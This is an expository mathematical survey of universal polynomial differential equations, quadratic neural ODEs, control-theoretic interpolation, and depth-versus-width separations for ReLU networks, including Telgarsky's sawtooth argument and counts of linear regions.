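The construction stores the target in the digits of the starting values and reads them out as time passes. To store a sequence of bits $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$, Bournez and Pouly use the number

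$$\alpha = \frac{2b_0}{4} + \frac{2b_1}{4^2} + \frac{2b_2}{4^3} + \cdots$$

and the function $\sin(2\pi\alpha 4^t + 4\pi/3)$. Each unit of time multiplies $\alpha$ by another 4, which moves its base-4 digits one place to the left. The sine ignores whole turns, so the digits that have moved past the point no longer matter. For the bits 1, 0, 1 we get $\alpha = 0.53125$, and the function's values at times 0, 1 and 2 are about 0.95, $-0.97$ and 0.87. A positive value means 1 and a negative value means 0. A polynomial ODE can generate this function, with $\alpha$ entering only through the starting values.

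Between whole-number times, the sine takes values unrelated to the target, so Bournez and Pouly replace $t$ with a clock that stays very close to each whole number for half a unit of time. They store longer numbers in a similar way, and use a sequence of bits to signal when another variable should copy the next number. That variable hardly moves between signals, so its graph is very close to a staircase.

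This works for targets that stay between 0 and 1 and change slowly. For the rest, Bournez and Pouly first slow the target down and shrink it, approximate the result, and then undo both changes. They need a function that grows as fast as the target requires, generated by an equation that doesn't depend on the target. A chain of three integrators can produce $e^{e^{e^t}}$, and Émile Borel conjectured in 1899 that a system with $n$ variables could not outgrow a stack of about $n$ exponentials. Counterexamples from the 1930s refuted the conjecture for two variables. The construction adapts one of them, based on

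$$\frac{1}{2 - \cos t - \cos(\alpha t)}.$$

The denominator is zero only when both cosines equal 1. If $\alpha$ is irrational, this never happens for positive $t$, but both cosines can be very close to 1 at the same time. For an irrational $\alpha$ near 0.501, the fraction is about 12,700 at $t = 4\pi$. Suitable choices of $\alpha$ give a sequence of arbitrarily tall spikes, and integrating them gives a function that grows arbitrarily fast.

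But if $\alpha$ is exactly $1/2$, the denominator is zero at $t = 4\pi$ and the integral becomes infinite. Something similar happens for every rational $\alpha$, and there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every irrational one. An arbitrarily small change to the starting values can therefore make the solution blow up in finite time. A small enough change has little effect over a fixed period, because solutions depend continuously on their starting values, but following the target for longer generally requires more correct digits in those values.

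Bournez and Pouly did not write out the polynomials. They estimated that their construction needs more than 300 variables, but said this is probably very far from the minimum, since they did not try to reduce the number.

### Where the information about the target is

The polynomials and the number of variables are the same for every target and every tolerance, so everything specific to the target must be in the starting values. A counting argument shows how many digits these values need. There are $2^{9999}$ continuous functions that start at 0 and either rise or fall with slope 100 on each of 9,999 equal subintervals of $[0,1]$. Any two of them are more than 0.02 apart at the end of the first subinterval where they differ, so no solution can be within 0.01 of both. The starting values therefore need at least 9,999 bits, or about 3,000 decimal digits. A tolerance of 0.0001 requires about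 a million bits. The number of starting values stays the same, so the extra bits require more digits.

*Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018) recounts Borel's observation that the digits of one real number could encode the answers to every yes-or-no question that anyone can put into words. Physical quantities can store much less information. An analyzer with 300 shafts, each accurate to one part in a thousand, could hold only about 3,000 bits, less than a third of what the example requires.

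Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, uses the same trick to store any data set in one number and reads the data back by repeated doubling. Storing a thousand eight-bit values takes about 2,400 decimal digits. The method reproduces every stored value to within $1/256$, but it cannot predict new ones because it has learned no pattern in the data.

The theorem by Bournez and Pouly shows that iterating a fixed, simple rule is enough for universal approximation, without increasing the width or using an intricate activation function. It does not show that iteration describes functions more compactly. For an arbitrary target, the iteration mostly retrieves digits already stored in the starting values. Those digits can have a short description when the target does, because one can compute the starting values from $f$ and $\epsilon$. That computation assumes that $f$ is already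 available to any accuracy, so it does not cover learning a function from examples.

Precision is also a computational resource. According to *Relating the Computational and Logical Difficulty of Solving ODEs* (2026), the precision a polynomial ODE needs corresponds to a computer's memory, just as curve length corresponds to time, provided that small errors don't change the answer. The universal ODE doesn't meet this condition because of the blow-ups. A digital simulation would need enough digits to store the target and follow the solution for the required time.

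Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, in the blog post *Modeling Reality* (2017), take the universality theorem as evidence that differential equations are very powerful, and perhaps too powerful to be useful as models. If one equation can match every set of measurements, a close match is not evidence that the equation describes the system. Couturier and Jacquet raise a related concern about biology, where researchers often fit equations with many variables to very small data sets.

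## Quadratic neural differential equations: depth as time

A very deep network can behave almost like the numerical solution of a differential equation, with the layers as time steps. The connection comes from residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + V(x_k, \theta_k).$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of layer $k$, and all layers have the same width. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that very deep networks had been notoriously hard to train, and that this design made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers.

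Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation $x' = f(x,t)$ numerically, uses a formula of the same form. It moves the state by $h\,f(x,t)$, where $h$ is a short time step, then recalculates the rate of change and repeats. If $V = hf$, each layer is one step. In *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Kuntz (2026) set $h = T/L$ for $L$ layers and a total time $T$. Adding layers then shortens the steps, and the network's output approaches the exact solution at time $T$. A neural ODE uses the differential equation itself as the model. The input sets the starting state, training adjusts the coefficients of $f$, and a numerical solver calculates the state at time $T$.

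The limit holds if the layers take their weights from a fixed, bounded function of time, the activation is smooth, and the inputs come from a bounded region. Trained weights are harder to handle because nothing forces neighboring layers to have similar weights. The convergence results that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues review either assume that the best weights vary smoothly over time or add a penalty for weights that change quickly from layer to layer.

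A network with large steps can also compute functions that no differential equation in the same variables can. One Euler step of length 1 for $x' = -2x$ takes $x$ to $-x$, so it swaps the points 1 and $-1$. No differential equation on the line can do this, because the solutions starting at 1 and $-1$ would have to cross, and two solutions that meet at the same time must be identical. For the same reason, an equation with $x$ as its only variable can't compute $x^2$, which sends 1 and $-1$ to the same point.

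An extra variable removes this obstacle. If $x$ stays constant while a second variable starts at 0 and grows at rate $x^2$, the second variable equals $x^2$ at time 1. Kuehn and Kuntz prove that $n + q$ state variables are enough to compute every continuous function with $n$ inputs and $q$ outputs, if the rates of change can be arbitrary functions. A network therefore needs a few units of width that extra depth can't replace.

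### The quadratic model

Allowing arbitrary rates of change would put all the complexity into the equation. Hanson and Raginsky instead allow only constant, linear and quadratic terms:

$$y_i' = b_i(t) + \sum_{j} a_{ij}(t)\,y_j + \sum_{j,k} q_{ijk}(t)\,y_j y_k, \qquad i = 1,\dots,W.$$

The $d$ inputs are the starting values of the first $d$ variables, and the other variables start at 0. The output is a weighted sum of the final state. The coefficients stay constant during each of $D$ time segments and may jump between them. The width is $W$, and $D$ is a first measure of depth. *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) points out that in a polynomial ODE with fixed coefficients, by contrast, a single flow replaces any rule for composing functions.

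Limiting the equation to quadratic terms costs little, because extra variables can absorb higher powers. For example, take $y' = y^3$ and add the variable $z = y^2$. Then

$$y' = yz, \qquad z' = 2yy' = 2y^4 = 2z^2,$$

and both equations are quadratic. The new variable has to start at $y(0)^2$ rather than 0. A preliminary segment can arrange this by holding $y$ fixed and setting $z' = y^2$ for one unit of time. The same method works for every polynomial ODE, including the universal one that Bournez and Pouly constructed. It lowers the degree at the price of more width.

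### Tanh, logarithms and products

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is an S-shaped activation function like the sigmoid, but its values run from $-1$ to 1. It is the solution of $y' = 1 - y^2$ that starts at 0, so $y(1) = \tanh 1 \approx 0.762$. To solve this with ten Euler steps, we apply

$$y \mapsto y + 0.1\,(1 - y^2)$$

ten times. The results are 0.1, 0.199, 0.295, 0.386, 0.471, 0.549, 0.619, 0.681, 0.734 and 0.780. The final error is about 0.019, and a hundred steps would reduce it to about 0.002.

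Each step needs the result of the previous one, so this calculation is a residual network with ten layers and one squaring unit in each. Better solvers need fewer steps. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method can cover the whole interval in one step and gives 0.747, slightly more accurate than ten Euler steps. But that step evaluates the rate of change four times, and each evaluation after the first uses the previous one.

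For a network, we need $\tanh(a)$ where $a$ depends on the input. The equation $y' = a(1 - y^2)$ gives this at time 1, but $a$ is now a state variable, so $ay^2$ is cubic. Hanson and Raginsky therefore add the variable $z = ay$:

$$y' = a - yz, \qquad z' = a^2 - z^2.$$

If $y$ and $z$ start at 0 and $a$ stays fixed, $y$ reaches $\tanh(a)$ after one unit of time.

They get the logarithm of a positive number $\xi$ from the equations $u' = -u^2$ and $v' = u$, starting at $u = \xi - 1$ and $v = 0$. The solution for $u$ is $(\xi-1)/(1+(\xi-1)t)$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is $\ln \xi$. Once the logarithms of several numbers are available, another equation can multiply powers of those numbers. For two numbers it is

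$$p' = (w_1 \ln x_1 + w_2 \ln x_2)\,p, \qquad p(0) = 1,$$

which gives $p(1) = x_1^{w_1} x_2^{w_2}$. Running it with the signs of $w_1$ and $w_2$ reversed divides the result out again, so the same variable can be used for the next product.

One segment is enough here for any exponents, including $x^{16}$, which takes four layers of squaring units. A segment is therefore not equivalent to a layer. It may take many solver steps, depending on how large the coefficients are.

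### Approximating smooth functions

Hanson and Raginsky's first theorem is about functions on the cube $[0,1]^d$ whose values and derivatives up to order $n$ are at most 1 in size. For every tolerance $\epsilon$, some quadratic neural ODE stays within $\epsilon$ of such a function everywhere on the cube and has

$$W = O\!\left(\epsilon^{-1/n}\right) \text{ states} \quad \text{and} \quad D = O\!\left(\epsilon^{-(d-1)/n}\right) \text{ segments}.$$

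The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times", where the constant may depend on $d$ and $n$ but not on $\epsilon$.

The proof adapts a method that Dmitry Yarotsky developed for ReLU networks. It divides each side of the cube into $N$ intervals and takes the Taylor polynomial of degree $n-1$ at every grid point. Each polynomial is accurate near its own point, so the proof has to blend them with weights that are close to 0 far from that point and always add up to 1. In one dimension, the difference between two neighboring tanh steps has the right shape:

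$$\psi_k(x) = \tfrac12\tanh\big(c(x-\gamma_k)\big) - \tfrac12\tanh\big(c(x-\gamma_{k+1})\big).$$

The numbers $\gamma_k$ are the midpoints between grid points, and $c$ sets the steepness. The two bumps at the ends of the interval need only one tanh each. In $d$ dimensions, the weight for a grid point is a product of $d$ bumps, one for each coordinate. The blended function differs from the target by at most

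$$\frac{d^n}{n!}\left(\frac{2^d}{N^n} + \big((N+1)^d - 2^d\big)\,\delta\right),$$

where $\delta$ is an upper limit on each bump's height outside its own neighborhood. A finer grid reduces the first term, and steeper steps reduce $\delta$.

The ODE computes the logarithms of all the bumps and of the inputs in its first seven segments, with a positive constant added to each input so that its logarithm exists at 0. Each term in the blended sum is then a coefficient times a product of powers, which takes one segment to compute. With $d(N+2)$ free variables, the ODE computes that many terms in parallel, adds them to a running total in the next segment, and repeats this for the next batch.

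For functions of two variables with two bounded derivatives, we can put numbers into the formulas. If we split the allowed error equally between the two terms of the bound, then $N = 4/\sqrt{\epsilon}$:

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Intervals per side | Terms in the sum | States | Segments | Steepness $c$ needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 40 | 5,043 | 169 | 128 | about 540 |
| 0.0001 | 400 | 482,403 | 1,609 | 1,208 | about 9,000 |

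### How much of this is depth?

Hanson and Raginsky conclude that the model gets its expressivity primarily from depth. But in this example, width and the number of segments both grow nearly tenfold when the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100. Depth matters more when there are more inputs. With ten inputs and two derivatives, the same reduction in tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of states by 10 and the bound on the number of segments by a billion.

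With a single input ($d = 1$), tightening the tolerance increases only the width. For $n = 2$, the formulas give 35 states at a tolerance of 0.01 and 289 at 0.0001, with 11 segments in both cases.

But this split comes from how the proof organizes the calculation, and it is possible to move the growth into depth. For $d = 1$ and $n = 2$, the Taylor polynomials $P_k$ are straight lines, and we can rearrange the blended sum as

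$$\tfrac12\,(P_0 + P_N) + \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{N} \tanh\big(c(x-\gamma_k)\big)\,(P_k - P_{k-1}).$$

The ODE can compute these terms one at a time. In one segment, the variables $y$ and $z$ produce the tanh. In the next, the ODE multiplies $y$ by a linear function of $x$ and adds the product to the total. A third segment applies $y' = -ry$ and $z' = -rz$, which shrinks both variables almost to zero so that the ODE can use them again. A larger $r$ brings them closer to zero, so the error from reusing them can be as small as we like.

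This version has four state variables ($x$, $y$, $z$ and the total) at every tolerance. It uses $3N + 1$ segments, which is 46 for a tolerance of 0.01 and 427 for 0.0001. Width doesn't have to grow, at least in this case, which is better evidence for depth than the original construction provides.

With $d$ inputs, the sum still has on the order of $\epsilon^{-d/n}$ terms, whether the ODE computes them in parallel or one after another. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the size a quadratic neural ODE needs. Showing that depth has an advantage would also require a lower bound proving that shallow networks must be larger.

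### Stiffness as a measure of depth

Elapsed time and the number of segments are both unreliable measures of depth. As with analog computers, one can shorten the elapsed time by speeding up the equation, without changing the result. Hanson and Raginsky suggest measuring depth by stiffness instead, which is roughly how strongly the rates of change respond to small changes in the state. A simple solver needs many short steps to solve a stiff equation. Speeding up the equation makes it stiffer, so the solver needs shorter steps and the number of steps doesn't fall.

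The segment that computes $\tanh(a)$ is an example. When $a$ is large and positive, $z$ quickly approaches $a$. Near that value, an Euler step of length $h$ multiplies a small deviation by about $1 - 2ah$. If $h$ is greater than $1/a$, the deviation grows, so this segment needs at least about $a$ steps.

In the one-input example with 11 segments, the steepness $c$ has to be at least about 109 for a tolerance of 0.01 and 2,010 for 0.0001, and $a$ gets nearly as large as $c$. One of the 11 segments therefore takes more than 100 Euler steps at a tolerance of 0.01 and about 2,000 at 0.0001. So the sequential work grows with accuracy, although the number of segments stays the same. Solvers for stiff equations can take longer steps, but they have to solve an equation at each step, usually by repeated approximation.

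### Imitating a tanh network

Hanson and Raginsky's second theorem shows that quadratic neural ODEs can imitate ordinary feedforward networks with tanh activations. The ODE needs three segments for each hidden layer, and three times as many states as the network's width or number of inputs, whichever is larger. These numbers do not depend on the accuracy required or on the size of the network's weights.

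One group of variables holds the outputs of the current layer, and two more groups provide working space. In the first segment, the ODE computes the next layer's weighted sums in one of the spare groups while the old values decay. In the second, it applies tanh using the two equations for $y$ and $z$. In the third, the leftover values decay so that the working space is ready for the next layer.

Exponential decay never reaches zero, so each layer leaves a small residue that later layers can amplify. Greater accuracy requires faster decay, which takes larger coefficients but not more states or segments. The decay rates in the proof grow at most logarithmically with $1/\epsilon$, but they also grow with the number of layers and the size of the weights.

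The constants can be very large. If each layer has ten units and no weight exceeds 1, the proof allows the residue to grow by a factor of about $10^{21}$ per layer. With ten layers, the first decay rate is above 480, and Euler's method needs at least 240 steps for that segment alone. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical network would probably amplify the residue much less.

The method also works for other activations that quadratic ODEs can generate, such as the arctangent and $\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of the ReLU. But the theorem doesn't show that depth has an advantage over width. For a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, it gives an ODE with 30,000 states and three segments. Networks with one hidden layer are already universal, so the ODE's universality can come from width as well as depth.

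### New directions from alternating motions

Control theory provides more general evidence that a fixed width can be enough. It treats the weights of a neural ODE as controls that steer the state. The same controls act on every input, so a single schedule has to steer all the inputs to their different targets at once. This is possible with only a few basic motions, because alternating between them can produce new ones.

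Consider a point in the plane with two available motions. Motion $U$ moves it to the right at speed 1. Motion $V$ moves it up at a speed equal to its horizontal coordinate, so at the origin $V$ does nothing. Now start at the origin and apply $U$, $V$, the reverse of $U$ and the reverse of $V$, each for a time $t$:

$$(0,0) \to (t,0) \to (t,t^2) \to (0,t^2) \to (0,t^2).$$

The point has moved straight up, although neither motion could do that at the starting position. The new direction is the Lie bracket of the two motions,

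$$[U,V](x) = DV(x)\,U(x) - DU(x)\,V(x),$$

where $DU$ and $DV$ are the matrices of partial derivatives. For smooth motions in general, this cycle moves the point by $t^2\,[U,V]$ plus an error of order $t^3$.

Moving this way is slow. With $t = 0.1$, a cycle of four moves covers a distance of 0.01, so covering a distance of 1 takes 400 moves. In this example a single cycle with $t = 1$ would also work, but usually $t$ must be small to limit the error.

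Brackets can also turn simple formulas into more complicated ones. *Deep neural networks, generic universal interpolation, and controlled ODEs* (Cuchiero, Larsson and Teichmann, 2019) gives the example of motions on a line with speeds $x^2$ and $x^k$, whose bracket is $(k-2)x^{k+1}$. Starting with $x^2$ and $x^3$, repeated brackets give $x^4$, $2x^5$, and eventually a multiple of every higher power. But each further bracket requires alternating between sequences that already alternate, so the number of layers grows exponentially with the length of the bracket.

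Their main theorem uses only five motions. For every dimension $m \geq 2$ and every bounded, connected open region, there are five fixed vector fields $V_1, \dots, V_5$, each assigning a velocity to every point, such that the equation

$$x' = u_1(t)\,V_1(x) + \dots + u_5(t)\,V_5(x)$$

can send any finite set of distinct points in the region exactly to any distinct targets there. The same five fields work for every data set of every size, and only the controls $u_1, \dots, u_5$ change.

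Inside the region, one of the fields is constant, two are linear and two are quadratic, so the system is a quadratic neural ODE. The proof shows that the fields' Lie brackets generate all polynomial vector fields. For any $N$ distinct points and any $N$ velocities, some polynomial field has those velocities at those points. If we treat the $N$ points as one point in a space of dimension $mN$, the brackets therefore span every direction at that point. The Chow–Rashevskii theorem, a classical result of control theory, then guarantees that some controls move the points from their starting positions to their targets.

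This is stronger evidence for depth than either of Hanson and Raginsky's theorems. The width stays equal to the number of inputs, the rates of change stay quadratic, and all the information about the data is in how five controls vary over time. Cuchiero and colleagues also prove that suitable randomly chosen fields work with probability 1 for almost every set of inputs, if the model has one extra trainable scaling factor. However, their theorem does not bound the size of the controls or determine where points outside the data set end up.

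Another result covers whole functions rather than finite data sets. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe a theorem that the continuous version of a residual network can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region with a fixed width. That width is twice the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is larger, plus one, so a width of five is enough to approximate a function with two inputs and one output to any accuracy. The theorem requires the activation or one of its derivatives to solve a differential equation with a quadratic right-hand side. Tanh qualifies because its derivative is $1 - \tanh^2$.

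Controls that alternate quickly make the equation stiff, so a solver needs many steps even if the total time is short. Hanson and Raginsky cite this as a reason to build their approximations directly instead of relying on Lie brackets.

In theory, the output of a neural ODE can also be written as that of a single-layer network with infinitely many units, as Hanson and Raginsky (2024) show in *Rademacher Complexity of Neural ODEs via Chen-Fliess Series*. The units compute repeated derivatives along the vector fields, and their output weights are repeated integrals of the controls. This form makes some properties easier to analyze, but it replaces a finite number of states with infinite width.

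### Exchanging width and depth to fit data

In a neural ODE with ReLU units, width and depth can trade off in a very simple way. In *Interplay between depth and width for interpolation in neural ODEs*, Álvarez-López, Hadi Slimane and Zuazua (2024) consider $N$ data points in $d \geq 2$ dimensions, moved by $p$ ReLU units. The width is $p$, while the number of state variables stays at $d$. They prove that the equation can send every point exactly to its target using $2\lceil N/p\rceil$ time segments, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up.

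In their construction, each unit pushes the points on one side of a flat boundary in a direction parallel to it, and leaves the points on the other side where they are. Parallel boundaries separate the points by their first coordinate, so the first point gets one push, the second gets two, and so on. We can therefore choose the pushes in order, each one correcting the next point. This corrects every coordinate except the first. Repeating the procedure with the points ordered by their second coordinate then corrects the first. Each unit can correct one point per segment, so each pass takes $\lceil N/p\rceil$ segments.

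For 100 points, one unit needs 200 segments, ten units need 20, and a hundred units need two. Every unit has $2d+1$ parameters in each segment, so in the plane all three arrangements have 1,000 parameters. The paper gives the minimum as $(4d+2)(N+1)$, at $p = 1$, but its own definitions give $(4d+2)N$, and every $p$ that divides $N$ achieves this. So depth has no advantage over width in parameter count in this construction.

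A follow-up, *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs* (Álvarez-López, Liverani and Zuazua, 2026), eliminates the switching between segments by keeping the weights constant and changing only the biases, at a constant rate. The boundaries then sweep through space at constant speed, and $2N$ units are enough to send $N$ points exactly to distinct targets. For 100 points in the plane, this takes 200 units and 1,200 parameters. It is still unknown whether a single layer of ReLU units can always do this exactly if the biases are also constant.

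The drifting biases also let the model steer whole regions, which matters for inputs outside the data set. Álvarez-López and colleagues prove that their model can move any finite number of separate convex regions into small balls around chosen targets. They argue that equations with constant coefficients suit this task poorly, because one region can block another's path. If the coefficients change over time, the blocking region can move out of the way first. The number of units their proof requires grows extremely fast as the gaps between regions shrink, and the smallest number that would work is an open question.

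## How composing layers multiplies linear pieces

Each layer of squaring units can double the degree of a polynomial. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and an extra layer can double the number of pieces. Counting pieces gives the lower bounds that the results on quadratic neural ODEs lack, because a shallow network that can produce only a limited number of pieces can't imitate a deep network that produces far more.

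### Folding an interval

The standard example is the tent map, which climbs from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 over the second half:

$$T(x) = 1 - |2x - 1|.$$

On $[0,1]$, two ReLU units are enough to compute it, because

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12).$$

The first term has slope 2, and the second lowers the slope to $-2$ from $x = 1/2$ onward. Adding a third term, $2\max(0, x-1)$, would keep the function at zero to the right of 1.

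Now apply $T$ to its own output. While $x$ goes from 0 to $1/2$, $T(x)$ covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second $T$ produces a complete tent. While $x$ goes from $1/2$ to 1, $T(x)$ runs back from 1 to 0 and the second $T$ produces another. The result has four pieces:

$$T(T(x)) = 4x,\quad 2-4x,\quad 4x-2,\quad 4-4x$$

on the four quarters of the interval, in that order. A third application splits each tent into two again, which gives eight pieces with slopes of $\pm 8$ and peaks at $1/8$, $3/8$, $5/8$ and $7/8$. After $k$ applications, the function $T^k$ is a sawtooth with $2^k$ pieces and slopes of $\pm 2^k$.

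Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, calls $T$ the mirror map. Applying $T$ is like folding an elastic strip in half and stretching it back to its original length. Whatever later layers do to the folded strip, they do to both halves of the original.

The weighted sum in the formula for $T$ can feed directly into the units of the next layer, so each application of $T$ needs only one hidden layer of two units. A network for $T^{20}$ has 40 units and 121 parameters, and its output has 1,048,576 pieces.

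### Adding pieces and multiplying them

A ReLU unit with one input bends at a single point. A weighted sum of $m$ units is straight between those points, so one hidden layer of $m$ units gives at most $m + 1$ linear pieces. To compute $T^{20}$ exactly, a single hidden layer would need more than a million units.

More generally, adding a function with $p$ pieces to one with $q$ pieces gives at most $p + q$ pieces, while composing them can give $pq$. In a network with $H$ hidden layers of $m$ units, each unit adds up at most $m$ functions from the layer before, and its activation can then split every piece in two. The output therefore has at most $(2m)^H$ pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

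There are also networks between the two extremes. A layer of 32 units can compute $T^5$, for example, and four such layers compute $T^{20}$. The following networks all compute $T^{20}$ on $[0,1]$:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 3,145,729 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,052,673 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 3,265 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 193 |
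| 20 | 2 | 40 | 121 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few extra layers. Adding a second hidden layer cuts the number of units by a factor of 512, but the number of parameters falls only to a third of what it was, because each unit in the second layer takes all 1,024 outputs of the first as input.

### Telgarsky's theorem

Telgarsky used a classification problem in 2015 to prove that a shallow network that can't compute $T^{20}$ exactly can't come close to it either. The problem consists of the $2^k$ points $0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k, \dots$, labeled 0 and 1 alternately. The sawtooth $T^k$ matches every label. For any other network, an output of at least $1/2$ counts as 1, and a lower output counts as 0.

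If the network's output has $p$ pieces, its predicted label is constant on each of at most $2p$ intervals. The true labels alternate, so the network misclassifies at least a third of the points in any interval that contains three or more. The remaining intervals contain at most $4p$ points in total. The network therefore misclassifies at least $(2^k - 4p)/3$ points, which is at least a sixth of them whenever $p \le 2^k/8$. For $k = 20$, every network with one hidden layer of up to 131,071 units, or two hidden layers of up to 181 units each, misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

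*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to average error and to many kinds of units. For every positive integer $k$ and any number of inputs $d$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units that differs by at least $1/64$, on average over the cube $[0,1]^d$, from every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k$ units. The number of units in each layer of the deep network stays bounded as $k$ grows.

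The deep network applies $T$ to its first input $k^3 + 4$ times and ignores the other inputs. Its output crosses $1/2$ once on each of its $2^{k^3+4}$ pieces, so its graph forms a row of triangular bumps alternately above and below that level. When only the first input varies, the line splits into at most $2^{k^3+2}$ intervals on which the shallow network's output stays on one side of $1/2$. That is about a quarter of the number of bumps, so a typical interval contains several bumps, about half of them on the opposite side of $1/2$ from the shallow network's output. After allowing for bumps that straddle two intervals, at least a quarter of all bumps are on the opposite side. On each of these, the error is at least the bump's distance from $1/2$, and adding up the areas gives the lower bound of $1/64$. A network that always outputs $1/2$ has an average error of $1/4$, so a shallow network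 can reduce that error by a factor of at most 16.

The exponent is 3 because the theorem also covers units whose pieces are polynomials, and composing those units multiplies the degrees as well as the number of pieces. For ReLU networks alone, Zhao gives a version in which $O(k^2)$ layers are enough and the error is at least $1/32$. Mukherjee and Talukdar compare the theorem to older results on logic circuits, where reducing the depth can also make the size grow exponentially. The sawtooth corresponds to parity in those results, since the value of $T^k$ at $i/2^k$ shows whether $i$ is odd.

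### How much the sawtooth proves

Up to $k = 12$, the theorem's deep network has more units than the shallow networks it is compared with. The first saving comes at $k = 13$, where the deep network has 4,402 layers and 6,603 units, and the shallow networks have 13 layers and 8,192 units. The function the deep network computes then has a slope of $2^{2201}$, a number with 663 digits. Predicting its output even roughly would require knowing the input to more than 600 decimal places. The 2015 argument needs much less extreme functions, but their slopes also grow exponentially with depth.

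Telgarsky pointed out that the Lipschitz constant of $T^k$ is exactly $2^k$, and that an analysis based on Lipschitz constants could erase the benefit of depth. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) also notes that the separation relies crucially on this steepness. The theorem compares $k$ layers with about $k^3$, so it leaves open what a single extra layer can save.

The 2016 paper also shows that functions like this are rare. The deep network can oscillate very many times, but it has little control over where the oscillations go. It correctly labels about $2^{k^3}$ points whose labels alternate. But if about $k^9$ points are labeled at random, then with high probability no choice of weights for a network of that size gets more than three quarters of them right.

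The comparison also depends on whether we measure a network by its number of units or by the size of its weights. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) use the weights in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*. For a ReLU network, their measure amounts to multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products. Leaving biases aside, each application of $T$ multiplies this total by $2 + 4 = 6$. The total is therefore $6^{20}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, for the network with 20 hidden layers that computes $T^{20}$, but only about $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ for the one with a single hidden layer and a million units.

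Nakhleh and Nowak prove that this holds in general for functions of one variable. For a given weight size, extra depth enlarges the set of available functions by at most a constant factor, regardless of the number of layers. They conclude that the sawtooth's advantage comes from layers that repeatedly stretch their input, not from the repeated nonlinearity itself. Telgarsky's comparison remains relevant because the number of units still determines how much computation a network needs. But weight size is often a better guide to which functions a trained network will favor, and by that measure the sawtooth is not evidence that depth helps.

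### Regions with many inputs

With several inputs, the counterpart of a straight piece is a linear region, a part of the input space where the network computes a single linear function. A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer bends along a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. Counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer therefore means counting the parts into which $n$ hyperplanes can cut a $d$-dimensional space. The maximum is

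$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j},$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ of the $n$ units. For $d = 1$ this is $n + 1$, as before.

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, made the first comparison of this kind between deep and shallow ReLU networks. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, then proved that $H$ hidden layers of width $n \ge d$ can produce at least

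$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{d} \right\rfloor^{d(H-1)} \sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions, where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down.

With two inputs, 40 units can produce at most 821 linear regions in a single layer, but at least 875,000 in four layers of ten. Each of the first three layers uses five units to fold the horizontal coordinate into five equal parts and the other five to fold the vertical coordinate, which stacks 25 squares on top of each other. After three layers, the stack contains 15,625 squares. The last layer cuts every square in the stack into the same 56 regions, which gives 15,625 × 56 = 875,000 regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) reviews and tightens the upper bounds, which put the maximum for this network below 10 million.

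Serra and colleagues prove, however, that if there are at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can produce more regions than the same units split equally among several layers. With at least 22 inputs, a layer of 22 units can produce every combination of active and inactive units, which gives $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, regions. Two layers of 11 produce fewer because, for example, when all 11 units of the first layer output zero, the second layer receives a constant input and can't divide that region further.

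Having many regions doesn't make a function useful. The four-layer network above has only 371 parameters for its 875,000 regions, so it can't adjust each region separately, and most are mirrored copies of each other. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this rigidity may help deep networks generalize, but this seems plausible only if the target function repeats in a similar way.

Regions can also differ by negligible amounts. The function $x + 10^{-9}\,T^{20}(x)$ has more than a million pieces but stays within one billionth of a straight line. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis in which many regions of trained networks had almost the same linear function as their neighbors. Trained networks also typically have far fewer regions than the bounds allow. A region count is most useful as a limit on what a network can do, because a function with too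 few pieces can't approximate a curve closely.

### Squaring with sawtooths

The sawtooth is more useful as a building block than as a target. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used it to approximate $x^2$ on $[0,1]$. He started from the line $x$, which equals $x^2$ at 0 and 1, and then repeatedly halved the intervals and corrected the approximation at the new midpoints. If two neighboring grid points are $a$ and $a + h$, the straight line between them is too high at the midpoint by

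$$\frac{a^2 + (a+h)^2}{2} - \left(a + \frac h2\right)^2 = \frac{h^2}{4}.$$

This doesn't depend on $a$, so every midpoint needs the same correction. The correction is zero at the old grid points and has equal peaks at the new ones, which makes it a sawtooth. The first correction is $T(x)/4$, the second is $T^2(x)/16$, and after $m$ of them we have

$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{T^s(x)}{4^s},$$

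with an error of at most $2^{-2m-2}$. At $x = 0.3$, for example, the first three sawtooths have the values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The approximation is $0.3 - 0.15 - 0.05 - 0.00625 = 0.09375$, compared with the correct value of 0.09.

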